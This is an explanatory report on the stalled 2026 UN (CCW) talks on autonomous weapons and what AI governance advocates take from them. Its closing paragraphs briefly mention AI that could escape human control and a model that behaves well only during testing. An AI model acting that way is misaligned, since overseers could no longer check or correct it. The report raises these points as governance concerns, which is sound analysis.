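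Supporters then focused on the November conference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York that September called on states to begin negotiating at the conference. The institute, an AI think tank, co-sponsored the forum with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders. On 12 November, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

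Guterres, who was due to leave office at the end of 2026, had also set that year as a deadline. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as a deadline for launching negotiations, but also mentions his hope for a legally binding deal within the year. By November it was too late to conclude a deal that year, though negotiations could still be launched.

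### The Review Conference of November 2026

There were two main proposals for a timetable before the conference opened. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol ready in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the question, circulated a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in 2027, 15 more in 2028, and a draft protocol by the end.

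Schialer's plan gave delegates five more days in total but delayed the result by a year, which suited governments that wanted a treaty but did not want to be rushed. Both plans included the most important words, "negotiations" and "protocol". Schialer and the conference's president-designate, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, began private consultations on the mandate on 28 October.

The conference began on Monday 16 November with a dispute over who could speak. The European Union is not a member of the CCW but attends as an observer, and observers are customarily allowed to speak. On the eve of the conference, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to challenge this long-standing custom, which could take up a day or more of the five-day conference. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous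 weapons treaty* (2026) confirms that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening day, and Løvold later reported that Russia blocked the agenda. Russia had also done this in March 2022.

Guterres asked the delegates by video to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). On Tuesday Pakistan called the mandate the decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Schialer's plan to finish by 2028 had clear majority support earlier in the week, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

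The wording then weakened in stages. The fullest account is Løvold's. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and some of what he reports is hallway talk. However, he quotes the drafts as they appeared on the screen in the closed meeting:

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
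| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

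By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which in UN drafting mark wording that states have not agreed on. Delegates were also arguing about what the new text should do. One version would mainly have "clarified" or "codified" existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". This was close to the American and Russian position that existing law is enough.

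Friday's "framework protocol" was probably an attempt to keep the word "protocol" while making it sound less demanding. According to Løvold, nobody really seemed to know what it was or how it would fit into the CCW, which is itself a framework.

Overnight, the majority gave up the assurance of a binding result, though one draft still contained a "presumption" that the instrument would be a protocol. The 2:00 a.m. version left the instrument's legal force to be decided later. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both terms were gone from the text. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. If so, the majority's concessions on legal status could not have won Russia over, because its delegation was not authorized to agree to any negotiations.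 The session ended just before 5:00, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

The American role is harder to establish. Løvold blames both countries for weakening the text during the week, but attributes the final objections to Russia alone. ABC News likewise reports that advocacy groups blamed the obstruction largely on Russia, though activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. The record of American involvement in the September experts' meeting is more specific.

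### What the new mandate allows

States will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, the CCW's members will keep talking until then. The mandate allows for a binding protocol but does not guarantee one. The states could adopt the finished instrument as a protocol at a later CCW meeting, but only by consensus.

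The change of verb matters less than the attention to it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee negotiated a treaty, although its mandate did name a convention as the product. The loss of "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in Geneva mattered more. "Protocol" would have settled the legal form, and "prohibitions and restrictions" would have settled roughly what the instrument had to contain. Without these terms, a state can argue in 2027 that a restatement of existing law would fulfil the mandate.

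Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Her view has some merit. The 2021 mandate covered only "possible measures", and the expert group then worked on a set of elements for an instrument. Its next task is to write the instrument itself, and it now has a deadline, which Human Rights Watch had noted was missing in 2022.

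Stop Killer Robots criticized a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose government had proposed the faster timetable, complained more mildly that "diplomats are very slow".

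The campaign has the stronger argument. In five years the CCW has moved from discussing "measures" to "elements" to an "instrument", but Russia and the United States accepted each step only in a form that committed them to nothing. The 2028 date puts some pressure on delegates, but states face no consequences for letting it pass, just as they faced none when Guterres's 2026 deadline passed.

### How many states want a treaty

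Reports of the conference give very different figures for the majority, because they count different things.

The lowest count is 98, from the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and reflects support at the midpoint of the conference. If all 98 were CCW members, they made up about three quarters of the membership. Bot Mutiny, relaying the Guardian, reports that "more than 100" states were pushing for a new law. This is a journalist's round number for much the same group and does not contradict the campaign's count.

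Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* counts votes in the First Committee, where all UN members can vote. The CCW has 128 members, so at least 35 of these votes came from countries that could not take part in the Geneva decision. Voting for an annual resolution is also a weaker commitment than asking for a treaty. Britain and India, which campaigners had named among the obstructing states in 2021, neither opposed nor abstained on the 2025 resolution. The campaign's August 2026 figure of 130 countries is more comparable to the 98, but it includes governments that had declared support elsewhere and did not repeat it in Geneva that week.

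The figure of 98 is the most useful of these numbers for judging what the CCW might have agreed without the veto, because it would comfortably have carried a vote. It is less useful for predicting how many states would join separate negotiations, because a government would have to commit itself knowing that Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

### After 21 November

Several advocates called for another forum as soon as the conference closed. The Future of Life Institute asked frustrated states to take the issue elsewhere, and Løvold wrote that those serious about protecting people would have to do so. Neither named a government ready to host the talks. In 2006, by contrast, Norway announced a separate process on cluster munitions on the last day of the CCW conference that had failed to act on them.

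The General Assembly does not offer a quick substitute. The First Committee approved its 2026 resolution before the Geneva conference failed, so states that now want the Assembly to convene negotiations would need to amend that text or propose a new one, and win a majority for it. Governments that preferred to wait for Geneva in 2025 can now say the CCW has until 2028.

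## What AI governance advocates take from the record

AI researchers joined this debate within months of the coalition's founding, and the Future of Life Institute has worked on it since 2015. Many of them worry that if governments cannot agree on rules for machines that choose whom to kill, they may not agree on rules for more powerful AI either. Several advocates have therefore tried to work out why the treaty stalled and what that implies for AI governance.

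### Russell on the campaign's arguments

The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell recounted his part in the debate in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a spring 2022 article for Issues in Science and Technology. Human Rights Watch had written to him in February 2013 to ask for his support, warning that robots might shoot children playing with toy guns. Russell came to regard this focus on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake.

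Rosert and Sauer had made a similar criticism in 2020, and the record supports it, since the United States was still citing precision that year. Russell adds that even very accurate machines would not settle the debate, because the argument from precision depends on armies using autonomous weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. If governments or armed groups use them more often, or in less clear-cut situations, more civilians could die even though each strike is more accurate.

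Russell also disputes the forecast by Human Rights Watch and twenty Nobel Peace laureates that fully autonomous weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years. His robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". When the CCW invited him to speak in 2015, he explained that all the components already existed, including small aircraft, the vision software of self-driving cars and the tactical software of video games. In one respect a weapon is easier to build than a self-driving car, because an army can accept a weapon that works 80 percent of the time, while mistakes by a car are unacceptable.

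The campaigners' long forecast probably did the campaign some harm. In November 2017 the Russian ambassador angrily dismissed Russell's presentation as science fiction, saying that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, which was close to the campaigners' own figure. A Turkish manufacturer had revealed the Kargu drone earlier that year.

Russell tried to appeal to states' self-interest instead of making humanitarian arguments. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and he estimated that a shipping container could hold a million such quadcopters. Since no one has to supervise each weapon, a few people could launch them all at once. Russell calls the result a cheap, selective and scalable weapon of mass destruction, which small states and armed groups could eventually afford.

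Russell thought the United States had already accepted this reasoning once. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969. But after the 2015 presentation, Russell was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and not with the Americans and British. He suspected that the Americans and British wanted to stay ahead of any enemy who might build AI weapons.

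The appeal to self-interest has worked no better than the appeal to humanity, at least on the governments Russell most wanted to reach. Nixon gave up biological weapons because he became convinced that they would make the United States less secure. Neither the United States nor Russia has reached that conclusion about autonomous weapons. Russell may still be right about the danger, but a government has to believe in it before it will support a treaty out of self-interest.

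### The open letter, the film and a ban on small weapons

Russell and his colleagues took the argument to the public in July 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that if any major military power pushed ahead, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable". It argued that because autonomous weapons need no rare materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". By Russell's count, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it.

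Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), doubted that there was an arms race. In a Future of Life Institute podcast from about 2020, he said that if there was one, it was strange "because no one is building the weapons". He knew of no military programme clearly aimed at full autonomy, and thought armies had good reason to keep people involved, since they want weapons that follow instructions and that an enemy cannot hack. Later events fit the letter's prediction better than Scharre's view. According to *What happens when war gets automated?*, which Matt Lerner wrote in 2026 for the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, the US military set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April.

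The short film *Slaughterbots*, which the Future of Life Institute funded, premiered at the CCW in November 2017. In it, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny quadcopter that hunts people, and unknown attackers then use such weapons against the US Congress and university students. Millions of people watched it, and Russell was pleased that stills from the film gradually replaced pictures of the Terminator in news stories.

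Scharre called *Slaughterbots* "very much science fiction" in a December 2017 article that CNAS (2017) excerpted. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the assumptions he objected to: that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences exist, that governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark wrote a point-by-point reply, and Scharre thanked them for it in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He later said he accepted that the technology was feasible but disagreed about how societies would respond to it.

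The evidence since then is mixed. Aguirre had estimated that such a drone might cost $100, or $400 per death after allowing for delivery and a 50 percent failure rate. Founders Pledge reports that Ukraine's drones can kill a soldier for around $1,000, although that figure does not separate autonomous drones from piloted ones. The film's terrorism scenario has held up less well. Founders Pledge had cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus about whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate someone by 2025, and the question resolved "no". Metaculus forecasters still see a 75 percent chance that such weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035.

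In late 2019 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and chair of the Future of Life Institute, invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. They discussed setting a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would ban only small anti-personnel weapons. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Such a minimum would rule out swarms as weapons of mass destruction while letting the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft.

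Russell thought this would be better than nothing but "far from ideal". States would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would keep pressing against the limit with smaller and cheaper designs, and a black market would probably develop. He believes that the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple.

Governments instead moved towards the two-tier approach, which is based on human control rather than size, so nobody knows whether the major powers would have accepted a limited ban. Russia's objections to prohibitions of any kind give some reason to doubt that they would have.

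### An early test for advanced AI

In an essay for the Future of Life Institute in about 2020, Aguirre called governing autonomous weapons a dry run for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can do. This gave people who worried about advanced AI a reason to care about these weapons. The EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* page lists his essay among writing on the subject for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and effort to where they do most good.

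Aguirre argued that autonomous weapons and AGI pose similar problems. In both cases, rivals have an incentive to race and neglect safety, much of the work may be secret, and people may lose control of systems they cannot predict. The systems are dangerous at first because they are incompetent and later because they are competent. He thought countries would need practice at cooperating before AGI arrived, but bodies such as the OECD tend to leave out military questions to make agreement easier. Autonomous weapons were unpopular with the public and with AI researchers, and few companies were lobbying for them. Aguirre therefore thought they offered the easiest available "win" in coordination between military powers, and that success would set a precedent.

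Despite his doubts about the film, Scharre accepted a modest version of this. He considered the stakes of autonomous weapons large but not existential. He thought the exact rules mattered less than the experience of agreeing on some, which would build "institutional muscle memory" among governments, scientists and campaigners. He pointed out that Stop Killer Robots had itself grown out of relationships formed in earlier campaigns.

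Autonomous weapons may never have been the easy case that Aguirre took them for, though if they were, the failure of states to agree on them so far is a bad sign for governing AGI. One critic replied to Aguirre at the time that AI weapons only looked easy to govern for now, and would become harder in proportion to their usefulness in battle. The war in Ukraine has proved the critic right. The failure in Geneva is therefore better evidence about governing technology that armies already depend on than about governing AI in general.

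States could evidently start other AI diplomacy without first succeeding in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. According to Boulanin, in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, diplomats discussed AI and security almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapons for a decade, until 2023, when they began to treat AI as a concern of its own. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes international efforts as growing in breadth and depth during 2025. It is less clear how much of Scharre's muscle memory carries over, because *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that much of the discussion of military AI and of other areas of AI governance takes place in separate expert communities.

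### The sceptics' replies

Aguirre's essay drew long replies from readers who shared his concern about AGI, some of whom thought a ban was the wrong model. One argued that governments would want to make sure people develop AGI safely rather than ban it, and that a ban on weapons would be poor preparation for that. Another thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that the first powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or commercial services, where a treaty about warfare would be of little use.

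Aguirre answered that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, and that the useful exercise was for rival powers to agree on which decisions people may hand to machines. He conceded that if AGI came from the private sector, work on weapons would be less relevant and bodies like the OECD more so. Since nobody knew whether it would, he wanted to prepare for both possibilities.

Commercial AI and autonomous weapons are harder to keep apart than the sceptics assumed. Private companies now build the most capable AI systems, which supports the sceptics' case, but armies want to use these systems too. Founders Pledge mentions a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the company's policy against letting AI kill without a human in the loop.

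One critic also objected that campaigners should have a workable proposal before they start a campaign. He or she doubted that requiring a "human in the loop" would achieve much, since an operator could sit in an office and press "confirm" without understanding the machine's choice. Another reader complained that the Future of Life Institute assumed good legislation must exist without showing what it was. Aguirre replied that experts had plenty of ideas once they met to discuss the problem. He also argued that without a treaty, armies would still adopt policies of their own.

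In Geneva, at least, negotiations were blocked in 2026 even though the expert group had a text and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on it. The lack of a definition was not decisive either, since Russia still refused to negotiate after the group had agreed on one. *Architecture Without an Architect?* attributes slow progress mainly to disputes over what counts as an autonomous weapon and as meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute (2024) had told diplomats that these disputes need not be settled first, because negotiators on cluster munitions left the definition until the end.

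The objection is stronger for the campaign's early years, when an agreed text might have made it harder to call the subject premature. It also has force on substance, because a treaty that required only a click of approval could pass and still change little. The deleted provision for human review of targets might have required more than that.

Finally, some sceptics feared that a weapons treaty would make companies and researchers less willing to cooperate with regulators, since a pointless or costly rule could damage the goodwill needed later for more important rules on AGI. Aguirre instead expected each agreement to create precedents and mechanisms for the next, and noted that the biotechnology industry had remained healthy under the biological weapons ban. The Geneva talks have not settled this question because there is no treaty whose effects anyone could observe.

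### Smaller agreements between the main powers

By contrast, in Founders Pledge's May 2022 *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, Christian Ruhl argued that a legally binding ban was not the most tractable solution. He advised donors to focus on the states most likely to build the weapons, possibly starting with talks between two countries, and on confidence-building measures, which are limited steps that make rivals' behaviour easier to predict. He cared most about whether AI could speed up a crisis and lead to nuclear war or a war between great powers.

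Aguirre had used a comparison to show why that risk could outweigh everything else. Suppose autonomous weapons replace soldiers, *N* of whom would have died, but raise the probability of a nuclear war that would kill *M* people. If the probability rises by more than *N*/*M*, the weapons would cause more deaths on average than they prevent. With 50,000 soldiers' deaths prevented and a billion deaths in a nuclear war, any increase above one in 20,000 is enough. The comparison does not show that autonomy raises the probability at all, and one critic thought a conflict would be less likely to escalate if fewer people died at the start.

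Founders Pledge has since claimed some success. It funded unofficial dialogues between Americans and Chinese about AI, and presidents Biden and Xi later publicly resolved to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Lerner attributes the agreement to years of patient work. That is plausible, though he is judging his own organisation's grants, and other causes are hard to rule out. This limit was also unusually easy to agree on. Scharre had called wiring autonomy into nuclear launch decisions "basically nuts", and a government gives up very little by renouncing what it does not want. The agreement shows that rivals can set a limit together, but it is weaker evidence that they would limit weapons they are both buying.

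In a 2026 article against "ban or bust" thinking, published on the news site Transformer before the November conference, Blanchard also explains why governments disagree about modest steps. Some fear that a weak agreement would use up the chance of a strong one, while others see it as a step toward law. Blanchard's institute, SIPRI, adds in a summary of the research behind the article that states may be missing an opportunity to connect the weapons talks with wider discussions of military AI.

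Those wider discussions have become harder too. More than 60 countries, including the United States, backed a voluntary blueprint for military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain, the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign the joint declaration, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Their refusal to sign even a non-binding text counts against the hope that softer measures are easier to get, although it leaves room for narrow agreements between two governments.

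### Leaving the CCW

The Future of Life Institute took the opposite course. As late as September 2026 it was still promoting calls for negotiations to begin in the CCW, but on 21 November Tegmark called the outcome "an empty agreement" and urged states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". He rejected the idea that international tensions were too high for new law. The institute's 2024 guide had already cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of treaties that states agreed on during the Cold War.

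These examples show that rivals can make treaties in bad times, but not that other states can do so without them, since Washington and Moscow supported both treaties. The landmine and cluster munition treaties are better precedents for acting without the rivals, but The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) links the recent European withdrawals from the landmine treaty to fear of Russia. Countries with that fear might also hesitate to give up autonomous weapons while Russia keeps them.

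Public opinion looks like less of an obstacle. Future of Life Institute polls of about 2,000 adults in each of three countries found that support for a treaty ranged from 87 percent in Germany to 94 percent in Britain. Uppsala University (2026) published similar advice in September: stop waiting for "CCW-style consensus" and build a coalition before armies depend on these weapons too much to accept limits. Lerner thinks autonomy is already part of military doctrine, in which case some of the time for doing this has already passed.

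Russell predicted in 2022 that the diplomacy would "inevitably" move to the General Assembly. He was partly right. The Assembly has voted on the subject every year since 2023, but it has left the drafting to the talks in Geneva.

### Red lines for AI in general

People who want international limits on other kinds of AI sometimes cite the Geneva talks as a warning. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed discussion in London in December 2025, where 76 experts considered "red lines", meaning uses or abilities of AI that no one should permit. Several participants wanted to pursue the military red lines through the existing UN talks and present them as interpretations of humanitarian law. Others worried that the many non-democratic states in those talks would stall or weaken the red lines.

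The worry about stalling was reasonable, but the explanation was incomplete, because the United States worked alongside Russia to weaken the text in September 2026. Relying on existing law also has a drawback, because both countries already argue that existing law is enough and could welcome such an interpretation as a substitute for new rules.

For AI in general, the participants broadly preferred gradual steps to waiting for an ambitious treaty. Governments could write safeguards into procurement contracts and rules for particular industries, or adapt model laws. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) also favours small steps, and proposes that roboticists set their own red lines. It cites the weapons talks as a sign of how hard agreement is, but describes the principles that states adopted in 2019 as encouraging. Those principles are a weak precedent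 because they are not binding. Roboticists could still adopt a professional code faster than states could agree on a treaty, because they do not need Russia's consent.

Governments also have more domestic options for regulating general AI than for regulating autonomous weapons. The London participants suggested holding AI companies to the safety policies they have already published and having licensed outside auditors test their models. A government can impose such duties on a company in its territory, but not on another country's army. The countries whose consent matters may also differ. The participants considered cooperation between the United States and China a prerequisite for any universal limit on AI that could escape human control, while in Geneva the objections in the final hours came from Russia.

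But they expected some of the same trouble. Governments could claim national security exemptions, and any threshold for self-improving AI would be somewhat arbitrary because the improvement is continuous. Compliance would also be hard to check if a model behaved well only during testing.
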